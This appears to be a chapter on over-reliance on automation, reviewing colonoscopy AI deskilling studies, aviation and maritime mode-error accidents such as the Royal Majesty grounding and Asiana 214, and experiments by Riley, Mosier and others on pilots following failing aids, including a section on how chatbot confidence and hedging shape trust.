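The logistic formula that compares trust with self-confidence illustrates this loop. A person who rates both at 7 would use the automation half the time. If lack of practice lowered their self-confidence to 6, they would use it 73 per cent of the time, so they would practise even less and their skill might decline further. Dependence can also grow because people often blame themselves for mistakes and keep relying on an AI that performs poorly, as Chong and colleagues found in research cited by Horowitz and Kahn.

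Airlines have a similar concern about pilots' manual flying, but the most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system arrived, it was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

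In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies done without the system (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

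Several things besides a loss of skill could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused it. The doctors were much busier in the later period. The study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from those three months, with and without AI, compared with 795 before, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre. Sánchez points out that changes over time, the season or a different mix of patients could also have affected the result.

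According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the decline was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance would tend to produce the same pattern, because a centre will usually do less well after an unusually good three months.

It is also unclear how much the decline would matter to patients. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods, at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. But these are so rare that the study could not have detected a drop of a fifth, about as much as the overall detection rate fell.

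A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

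| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

Only the inexperienced doctors did better with the system. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the system was removed than before they had used it.

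The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. They had gained nothing from the system, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Unlike the Polish study, which included small adenomas, the trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. These are easier to overlook, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

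The two studies, which share an author, Yuichi Mori, leave it uncertain whether using AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy without it. They measured only what doctors found, so they cannot show whether a loss of skill lowers self-confidence and increases reliance. A doctor who became less skilled without noticing might stay just as confident and so reject the system's correct advice too often.

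## Not knowing what the automation is doing

People may know how reliable a system usually is but not know which mode it is in at a given moment, what data it is using or whether it is working. They may then rely on it too much or too little.

Suppose a navigation app loses its satellite signal in a long tunnel. It keeps moving the car's marker along the map at the last known speed, and the driver does not notice that a small grey icon has replaced a small blue one. When the traffic slows, the marker runs ahead of the car, and the driver takes the wrong exit. If the app is right 99 per cent of the time with a signal and 60 per cent without one, and has no signal 1 per cent of the time, it is right 98.6 per cent of the time overall. A driver who trusts it to that degree is well calibrated on average but trusts it far too much in the tunnel. Persuading drivers to trust it less would mostly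 make them check it on open roads, where they rarely need to. Riley's model of automation use therefore includes uncertainty about the automation's state as well as trust.

Mistakes like this tend to begin when the automation changes mode or loses a source of data and the display gives only a weak sign of it. The person keeps acting as if nothing has changed, and the car, ship or aircraft drifts away from where they think it is.

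### Pilots and the flight management system

A mode is a setting that changes what the same action does. A mode error is doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. Aircraft automation also changes mode by itself, for example when the plane reaches a chosen altitude or its speed nears a safe limit, so pilots can be wrong about the current mode without having touched anything.

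Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of how pilots deal with the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. The system can fly a programmed route and has at least five ways of changing altitude. Pilots enter the route on a keyboard or set single targets, such as a speed or heading, with knobs on a separate panel. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active.

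Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45 per cent agreed that the system had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had experienced trouble with the system may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Sarter and Woods then watched 10 crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the basic procedures but still had trouble in the later sessions understanding how the modes worked together.

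In the third study, 20 pilots flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilots did, and during quiet periods the pilots answered questions about what the system would do next.

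| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who fully knew it |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 of 20 |
| Which two mode indications to expect during the take-off run | 5 of 20 |
| The height below which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| All three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 |

The take-off question is the clearest example of a mode error. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to take-off power. A pilot who pulls them back to stop the aircraft must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and three of them remembered it when the researchers asked about it directly. One of the four who included it did so only because they thought it was standard procedure. Two pilots said they would hold the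 levers back by hand, which would work as long as they kept holding them.

The question about the approach mode is harder to interpret, because a pilot needs only one way out of it and 13 pilots knew at least one. But seven of those 13 also suggested a method that would have failed. A pilot told by controllers to turn away from another aircraft may not have time to try a second method.

Late in the flight, the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to mark a failure.

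Sarter and Woods chose situations that had caused trouble in their earlier studies, so the scores are weak evidence of how often pilots misunderstand the system on an ordinary flight. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks. Experience made a large difference to only three of the tasks, perhaps because airline pilots seldom abandon a take-off or lose a glideslope, and so get little practice at dealing with either. Some pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

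Sarter and Woods also describe how a mode can change as a side effect of something else. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude. That normally only sets a new target, but because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, it also set the engines to idle and made the aircraft descend to maintain its speed. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

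### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in June 1995 after its GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the satellite antenna's cable came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only the ship's speed and heading. This method doesn't account for wind or current, which were both pushing the ship west.

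The receiver marked the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, and its small screen began to show "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' main console, and whoever installed the system had not connected the receiver to an external alarm.

The autopilot could not detect the change either. The receiver flagged its positions as invalid, but the two manufacturers had interpreted an industry standard differently, and the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if its own dead-reckoning estimate and the GPS position were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they always matched.

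The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so this did not reveal the error either. They could have checked the position independently with Loran-C, a radio system that used stations on land. The ship was 17 nautical miles off course after about 34 hours (Lee and See give 24), an average drift of half a nautical mile an hour. At that rate, an alarm set to sound when the GPS and Loran-C positions were two nautical miles apart would have gone off after about four hours.

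The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them before. Earlier interruptions of the satellite signal had usually set off the position alarm and made the map on the radar screen jump about, so they took the steady map and the lack of an alarm to mean that the signal was good. They were wrong about the system's state, but their general trust in it was not unreasonable, because the receiver had worked well for more than three years.

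The officers' mistakes in the last few hours are harder to excuse. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy, though glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. Soon after 8.30, lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket Island. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. After 10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

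The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, along with their training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to act on these cues. "Over-reliance" describes the last hours better than the first day. On the first day, nothing the officers could see from the bridge contradicted the map, though they still had good reason to check it against an independent source, as is ordinary seamanship. By the last evening, the second officer was following the map despite several pieces of contrary evidence, as Skitka's students followed their aid when the gauges contradicted it.

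The ship ran aground with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. A shallow-water alarm could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes earlier, but the crew had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, when it should have been at 3 metres.

### Strasbourg and San Francisco

On the Royal Majesty, a part had failed. Automation can also surprise its users while doing exactly what its settings require, so an excellent record of working correctly does not protect against mode errors.

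On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that the captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 in the A320. The aircraft began its final descent at about the right place, but it came down at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800, and the crew did not correct this, according to the official conclusions reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

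The commission could not establish with certainty why the A320 descended so fast. One possible explanation is a mode error. Pilots could set the descent as either a vertical speed or an angle, using the same knob and the same small display. Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* gives the crew's planned angle as 3.3 degrees. The captain may have dialled in 3.3 while the system was still in vertical-speed mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. He may also have intended to use vertical speed and dialled 3.3 out of habit, after settling on that angle in the briefing. Another possibility is that the control unit was faulty. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* notes that the commission thought the design of the controls could have contributed whatever the cause.

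The crew had little time to find the mistake. Controllers had cleared the aircraft to 5,000 feet, and it hit the mountain at about 2,600. That descent takes 43 seconds at 3,300 feet a minute, compared with three minutes at 800. The crew were also busy with their heading for much of the approach, after controllers had guided them to a position that left them several tasks to do at once.

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)* describes the sequence. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. It began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude he had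 selected earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, where it no longer controls airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

The NTSB listed the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. It also found that Boeing's documentation did not adequately describe these complex systems. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. They therefore had little practice flying approaches by hand. The pilots appear to have relied on a speed control that was off, and no opinion about its general reliability would have corrected this. But their displays showed the airspeed, and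 they could have checked it without understanding the modes.

### Noticing a failure, explaining it and correcting it

People have to notice a silent failure before they can respond to it, but noticing it is often not enough. At about 10.20 p.m., the Royal Majesty swerved. The second officer noticed at once and took over the steering, but he did not know why the ship had swerved. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He checked the ship's position and ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded at 10.25, before the helmsman could respond.

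All the pilots in the simulator eventually learned that the glideslope signal had failed, but only 54 per cent could explain what this meant for the aircraft's descent. Only 15 per cent knew how the consequences differed below 1,500 feet, where a signal failure would also disconnect the autopilot.

People can sometimes correct a problem without knowing its cause. The Asiana crew could have abandoned the landing and climbed away as soon as they saw that they were too low and slow, whatever mode the throttle was in. The NTSB found that they delayed doing so after becoming aware of the problem. One reason may be that people who do not understand a problem spend time trying to find its cause. A procedure that sets in advance when to abandon a landing can save that time.

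An alarm that continues until someone responds alerts users to a failure they might otherwise miss, and the NTSB recommended that GPS manufacturers fit such alarms. They are less useful when the automation is working but its answer may be wrong, because the user then needs to know how likely the answer is to be right and what else might be true.

### Aids that show their own uncertainty

Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two kinds of aid for this problem. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing the icing condition, and nine had a command display showing how to respond.

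| Aid's information | Share of approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30 per cent |
| Accurate | 18 per cent |
| Inaccurate | 89 per cent |

Accurate information prevented 12 stalls per 100 approaches, while inaccurate information caused an extra 59 per 100. If pilots behaved the same way however often the aid was wrong, it would have to be right more than 83 per cent of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. This is well above the limit of about 70 per cent that Wickens and Dixon estimated, because here a wrong answer caused about five times as many stalls as a right one prevented.

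Wrong information did more damage with the command display, especially when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that designers should prefer status displays in dangerous work unless an aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who learns that there is ice on the tail can check that diagnosis against how the aircraft is handling, but has less to check when the display gives only a command. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

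In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested whether pilots would do better with an aid for the same problem if it displayed its confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw a continually updated indication of its confidence in its current diagnosis. The second group had significantly fewer stalls, was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

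Someone who knows only that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time has the same reason to follow it in every case. If the aid also shows a confidence level that varies with its accuracy, they can follow it when its confidence is high and look for other evidence when it is low.

Confidence figures brought no extra benefit to the people judging coloured dots in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, whose aid was so accurate that they had few errors to avoid. The pilots could also watch how the aircraft responded and change course, whereas the people judging dots had to give a single answer. Either difference might explain the results, but no experiment has compared the two situations.

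### Chatbots that sound sure

A chatbot's state can be as hard to read as the GPS receiver's. A chatbot that normally searches the web may answer from its training data instead, and the answer may read exactly the same. Wrong answers can also be as fluent as right ones. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people adopted most of the wrong answers that a chatbot confidently argued for.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people read a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

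The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence in each answer, so that answers likely to be wrong came with an expression of doubt. People's estimates of the model's accuracy improved, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were rating the answers, and ratings only partly predict how people use advice.

For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. How much people rely on a system therefore depends partly on phrasing that is unrelated to its accuracy.

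Hedging helps only if a chatbot hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a person working alone would get 70 per cent of any subset right. The chatbot sounds sure on 60 questions, and the person accepts those answers and answers the other 40 alone.

| The chatbot's expressions of doubt | Right answers when it sounds sure | Right answers from the person | Total |
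|---|---|---|---|
| Match its accuracy (95 per cent right when sure) | 57 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 85 |
| Fall at random | 48 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 76 |

Following the chatbot every time would give 80 right answers. Well-placed doubt adds five and random doubt loses four, although the person behaves the same way in both cases and would look equally careful to an observer. A chatbot that hedged every answer would be no more useful for deciding which answers to doubt than one that never hedged, because its wording would be the same whether it was right or wrong. Designers have also tried using explanations and colour codes to mark which answers deserve a check.

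## Airline pilots who keep using failing automation

In the 1990s Victor Riley, a researcher at Honeywell, gave professional pilots an aid that failed during a computer task, and about a third of them kept using it throughout the failure. Whether this was over-reliance depends on what the pilots knew, what they would have lost by switching the aid off, and how closely the task resembled flying.

### Riley's model of reliance

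Starting in 1989, Riley argued that trust alone does not determine whether people use automation. He thought the decision depended on a complex relationship among trust, self-confidence, workload, skill and other variables, according to *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002). He used "reliance" to mean the probability that an operator will use the automation, and diagrammed the factors that might raise or lower it. In *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* (1995), Riley urged cockpit designers and certifiers to learn how pilots make this choice, because their choices can cause subtle but severe problems.

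Suppose a pilot is approaching a busy airport in cloud at the end of a long day. The pilot trusts the autopilot because it has worked for years. The pilot has not flown an approach by hand for months and is therefore less confident about doing so, and radio calls are adding to the workload. These all favour leaving the autopilot on. If the pilot then suspects that the autopilot has stopped following the radio beam to the runway, the danger of a mistake favours taking over, but doing so would add to the workload. The factors therefore affect one another as well as the decision.

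Gawron reproduces the 1996 version of the diagram, in which solid lines mark links that experiments had supported and dotted arrows mark hypothesized links. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review, counts 14 factors in the version that Parasuraman and Riley published in 1997. In the experiments Gawron describes, Riley varied the aid's reliability, the workload and the uncertainty. These experiments could not test the links from fatigue or danger, but other researchers have since studied both.

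| Factor | Effect one might expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and self-confidence | People use automation when trust exceeds self-confidence | The pasteurisation experiments support this for operators followed over time |
| Workload | Busy people hand over more work | Riley's students used the aid more when busy, but later results are mixed |
| Reliability | People drop an aid that fails | Riley's students did not |
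| Uncertainty about the automation's state | People keep using an aid because they cannot tell that it has failed | Simulator flights and accidents provide examples |
| Task complexity | Hard tasks lower self-confidence and so raise use | A few studies of continuously running automation found no effect |
| Fatigue | Tired people hand over more work | Tired drivers did so in one simulator experiment |
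| Danger | People take over when a mistake would be costly | Drivers did so in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues |

An airline whose pilots ignore a good aid could use the diagram to find that they trust the aid but have no time to set it up, in which case a lecture on the aid's reliability would not help. But the diagram does not show how strong each link is. High trust, low self-confidence or a heavy workload could explain why a pilot leaves a faulty autopilot on, and low trust or fear of an accident could equally well explain why the same pilot turns it off. The diagram can therefore explain almost any decision afterwards without predicting it, a difficulty that Parasuraman and Riley acknowledged.

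### Sorting characters and steering a marker

Riley tested his ideas with a simple computer game. Participants decided whether each character on a screen was a letter or a number while correcting random movements that pushed a marker away from its target. They could hand the sorting to an automatic aid whenever they liked. The aid was right 90 per cent of the time when it was working well and 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when it was failing.

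Whether to use the aid depends on how much the sorting interferes with the steering. Suppose each of 100 characters is worth a point, and a person who sorts by hand gets 97 right but loses 20 points through worse steering. The totals are then:

| Who sorts the characters | Points for sorting | Points lost in steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 97 | 20 | 77 |
| The aid, working | 90 | 0 | 90 |
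| The aid, failing | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With these invented figures, the best strategy is to use the aid while it works and stop when it fails. Someone who sorted by hand throughout would lose 13 points per 100 characters in the good periods, and someone who used the aid throughout would lose 27 in the bad periods.

Riley's first participants, who were undergraduates, did not follow this strategy. Only 35 per cent used the aid under normal conditions, and 50 per cent when the workload was high. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the students as favouring manual operation even when it was clearly not the best choice. Yet the share using the aid did not fall after it failed. If 40 per cent of students used the aid whatever its condition, they would average about 82 points in the good periods and 66 in the bad ones, when they could have averaged 90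 and 77. The group would have relied on the aid too little in the good periods and too much in the bad ones.

A constant share of users can also hide changes by individuals. If five students gave up on the aid after it failed and five others tried it for the first time because they were falling behind, the total would stay the same. The students who never turned the aid on could not have contributed to a fall in use.

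Riley then repeated the work with pilots. According to *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, the 34 professional pilots tended to use more automation than the 30 students, but the two groups reacted similarly when the automation's reliability changed. Use also depended heavily on the individual.

One third of 34 pilots is about 11 people, and with a sample that small, the share of all such pilots who would do the same could be anywhere from about 19 to 49 per cent. The figure is also hard to compare with the students' 35 to 50 per cent. It includes only pilots who used the aid for the entire failure, while the students' figure includes those who used it under particular conditions, some of whom may have done so only briefly. The students' steady use suggests that many of them also kept going. The experiments are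 therefore good evidence that some professional pilots keep using a failing aid, but poor evidence that being a pilot is the reason.

### Habit, hope, inattention and low stakes

Pilots might have left the aid on out of habit. They spend their working lives with automation that nearly always works, and their airlines' procedures often require them to use it. In an experiment by Freedy and colleagues, which the 2017 survey also covers, people supervised a simulated robotic ground vehicle. They were more likely to use a vehicle of medium ability if they had previously worked with a better one than if they had worked with a worse one. Pilots who came to Riley's game from excellent autopilots may likewise have been more willing to use his aid.

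Habit explains why the pilots initially used more automation than the students. It explains their persistence less well, since the students reacted to failure in much the same way without years in a cockpit. Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar reluctance to change in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, where participants who had set a pump or heater to automatic or manual control rarely switched during a session, even after a fault. People may be slow to revise a decision about whether to automate a task, whichever option they first chose.

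Some pilots may not have noticed the failure, because a pilot who had handed over the sorting to concentrate on steering would have had little reason to look at the characters. Someone who watched the results could have detected it quickly. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the aid's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 50 per cent, and then sees it make three errors in six characters. Three errors are about 21 times more likely if the aid is failing than if it is working, so the chance that it has failed rises to about 53 per cent. After six errors in 12 characters, the chance is 96 per cent.

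A 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone suggests that people become quicker once they know what a failure looks like. Participants monitored simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that failed once early in the session and once late. According to Prinzel, they were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to the second. If inattention was the main reason for the pilots' persistence, fewer pilots should have used the aid throughout a second failure period in Riley's game.

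A pilot who did notice the failure might have expected the aid to recover. In the invented scoring, leaving a failing aid on loses about a quarter of a point per character. If the effort and lost concentration of switching it off and later on again are as bad as losing five points, waiting is better as long as the aid recovers within about 18 characters. Experience may encourage people to wait, since automation often starts working again, as it did for Ebinger and colleagues' drivers. But someone waiting for recovery should eventually give up, so this explanation works only if the failure in Riley's game was short or the pilots were very patient.

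People also keep using automation they know is flawed, because it is useful overall. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the example of a warning system called Short-Term Conflict Alert. Controllers knew it had reliability problems but came to accept and rely on it because they understood its limits and saw its benefits. That reasoning would not justify using an aid no more accurate than a coin toss for long, but a pilot who found the steering very hard might have accepted less accurate sorting. If sorting by hand lost that pilot 50 points in steering, it would bring 47 points overall, slightly fewer than the failing aid.

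Finally, nobody could really crash in a game, so mistakes mattered little and there was not much reason to keep checking or to switch. Some of the students in experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues also had little at stake. They searched about 200 photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, then chose whether their own answers or an aid's would determine their pay on 10 of them, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each right answer. Even among those who learned that the aid had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers. If a student made 20 errors in 100 photographs and the aid made 10, that choice cost the student about 50 cents.

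Pilots might abandon a failing aid sooner in a real aircraft, just as drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study took over more often when the risk was higher. But higher stakes may have the opposite effect if taking over is itself dangerous. The F-16 pilots who kept a missile warning sensor on despite frequent false alarms had good reason to.

Riley's results cannot separate these explanations, but small changes to the game could. If most pilots turned the aid off when told that the failure was permanent, they had been expecting the aid to recover. If they turned it off when shown a running score, they had not been noticing the errors. If they turned it off when paid for accuracy, the stakes had been too low. Pilots who kept using the aid in all these conditions would be much better evidence of habit.

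A game is useful for studying this decision because no airline procedure required the pilots to use the aid, and the experimenter knew exactly when it was failing. It can show that even people with training and long experience may keep using a bad aid. But it cannot show how often pilots do this in flight, where they are usually alerted when automation disconnects, other instruments show what the aircraft is doing, and a colleague is watching. It also leaves out things that make real failures harder to handle, such as surprise, noise and automation that fails only once in years.

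### Engine checklists and fire warnings in simulators

More realistic experiments have also found pilots following automation when it is wrong. In one that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, pilots with an engine problem had to decide which engine to shut down. Of those with an electronic checklist, 75 per cent shut down the wrong one, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper checklist.

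A pilot choosing between two engines at random would be wrong half the time. Pilots using the electronic checklist were wrong more often than that, so it steered them towards the wrong engine, just as wrong directives led Skitka's students to press the wrong buttons. But pilots using the paper checklist also made errors, which shows that the problem was hard even without automation. The electronic checklist accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points between the two error rates.

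The weight this result deserves depends on the size of the groups. With four crews in each, 75 and 25 per cent would mean three crews and one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about half the time. With 20 crews in each, it would do so less than once in 100 times. Experiments in full simulators are expensive, so groups tend to be small.

Layton, Smith and McCoy found a milder version of the same problem in 1994. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, pilots who received a computer's poor plan for the rest of a flight explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan, though they were free to draw up other routes on the screen. A pilot who tries four routes is more likely to find a good one than a pilot who is equally good at judging routes but starts with the computer's and tries only one more.

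Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published the best-known simulator study in 1998. About 25 pilots of highly automated airliners flew scenarios in which some of the automation failed without alerting them. One scenario included a false engine fire warning.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Automation failures that pilots had to notice for themselves | Pilots missed 55 per cent |
| False engine-fire warning | All the pilots shut down the engine |
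| Pilots' memory of the false fire afterwards | 67 per cent remembered supporting signs that had been absent |

The first result is similar to the 41 per cent of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed, although the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Experience did not make the pilots reliable monitors. But the study had no comparison group flying by hand, so it is unclear how much of the 55 per cent was due to the automation.

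All of the roughly 25 pilots shut down the engine after the fire warning, so the true share of such pilots who would do so in that scenario is probably above 80 per cent. Shutting it down may not have been a mistake, because an airliner can fly on one engine and an engine fire can destroy the aircraft. If ignoring a real fire would be 50 times worse than shutting down a sound engine, a pilot should shut down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 2 per cent. Normal readings on other instruments might not reduce the chance that far. Shutting down is harder to defend near the ground, where losing half the thrust is dangerous and a few seconds spent looking at the instruments might change the decision.

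The false memories are stronger evidence of a problem, because no weighing of the risks can justify remembering a sign that was not there. The pilots may have seen the warning, expected the usual signs of a fire and believed at the time that they saw them. Or they may have shut down the engine because of the warning alone, and filled in the other signs when somebody later asked about the decision. The false signs would explain the shutdown only in the first case, but the pilots' accounts would mislead an accident investigator in both. The true figure behind the 67 per cent could be from about 45 to 85 per cent.

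Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, which had reduced errors among Skitka's students. It made no significant difference to the pilots, but those who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and careful pilots may have said they felt accountable because they were careful.

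The 2017 survey describes an experiment by Wickens and colleagues in which pilots flew with data and a highlighting system that they knew beforehand were only partly reliable. Reliability affected how well the pilots flew but had no measurable effect on how much they said they trusted the system, so their stated trust would not have revealed the effect on their flying.

### What pilots report about their own habits

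Hemant Bhana collected experienced airline pilots' strategies against complacency for an article that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 2010. The article describes how pilots now spend less time working out routes and descents and more time deciding whether to accept the computer's, because a modern flight management system computes them more accurately than any person can. This takes different skills from handling the controls, including interpreting large amounts of computed data quickly.

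A pilot can catch a large computer error with rough mental arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, an airliner needs about three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so a descent from 30,000 feet takes about 90 miles. If the system plans to begin the descent 40 miles from the airport, the pilot knows that something is wrong. The check takes seconds, but only pilots who still do such sums in their heads will make it.

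In *Safety Culture, Training, Understanding, Aviation Passion*, Petitt (2019) designed a questionnaire to relate pilots' inclination to use automation to their training, their understanding of the aircraft, their airline's safety culture and their enthusiasm for flying. Most experiments instead vary features of the automation. But a pilot may rely on an autopilot because the airline discourages hand-flying, regardless of what the pilot thinks of the autopilot.

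Bender et al. (2025) interviewed four instructors and seven pilots in training. The trainees tended to rely on automation but felt ready to fly by hand. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the trainees' confidence does not show that they were ready. For a 2019 dissertation, Aysen Taylor asked commercial pilots for their views of automation, and some then tried a design with reinforced cues in a simulator. Those pilots found the cues helpful when a system failed unexpectedly, but this test was also small.

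Pilots can report which modes they prefer and how often they fly by hand, but they cannot report failures they never noticed. The pilots Mosier studied also remembered signs that had not existed. Aircraft and simulator records are better evidence of what pilots do, but interviews are more useful for finding out why.

### How well do pilots keep their flying skills?

A pilot who doubts their ability to fly by hand has a reason to leave doubtful automation on, so pilots' skills matter to Riley's question. Most airline flights give little practice in hand flying, because the autopilot is on for most of the journey and two or more pilots may share a single landing on a long flight.

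Casner et al. (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation available. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. According to Inside Science, these cognitive skills need practice.

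American rules on recent flying experience already reflect this difference. Casner points out that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months and still fly by instruments, which demands more thought. Yet under these rules, a pilot who spends every week watching an autopilot counts as being in practice.

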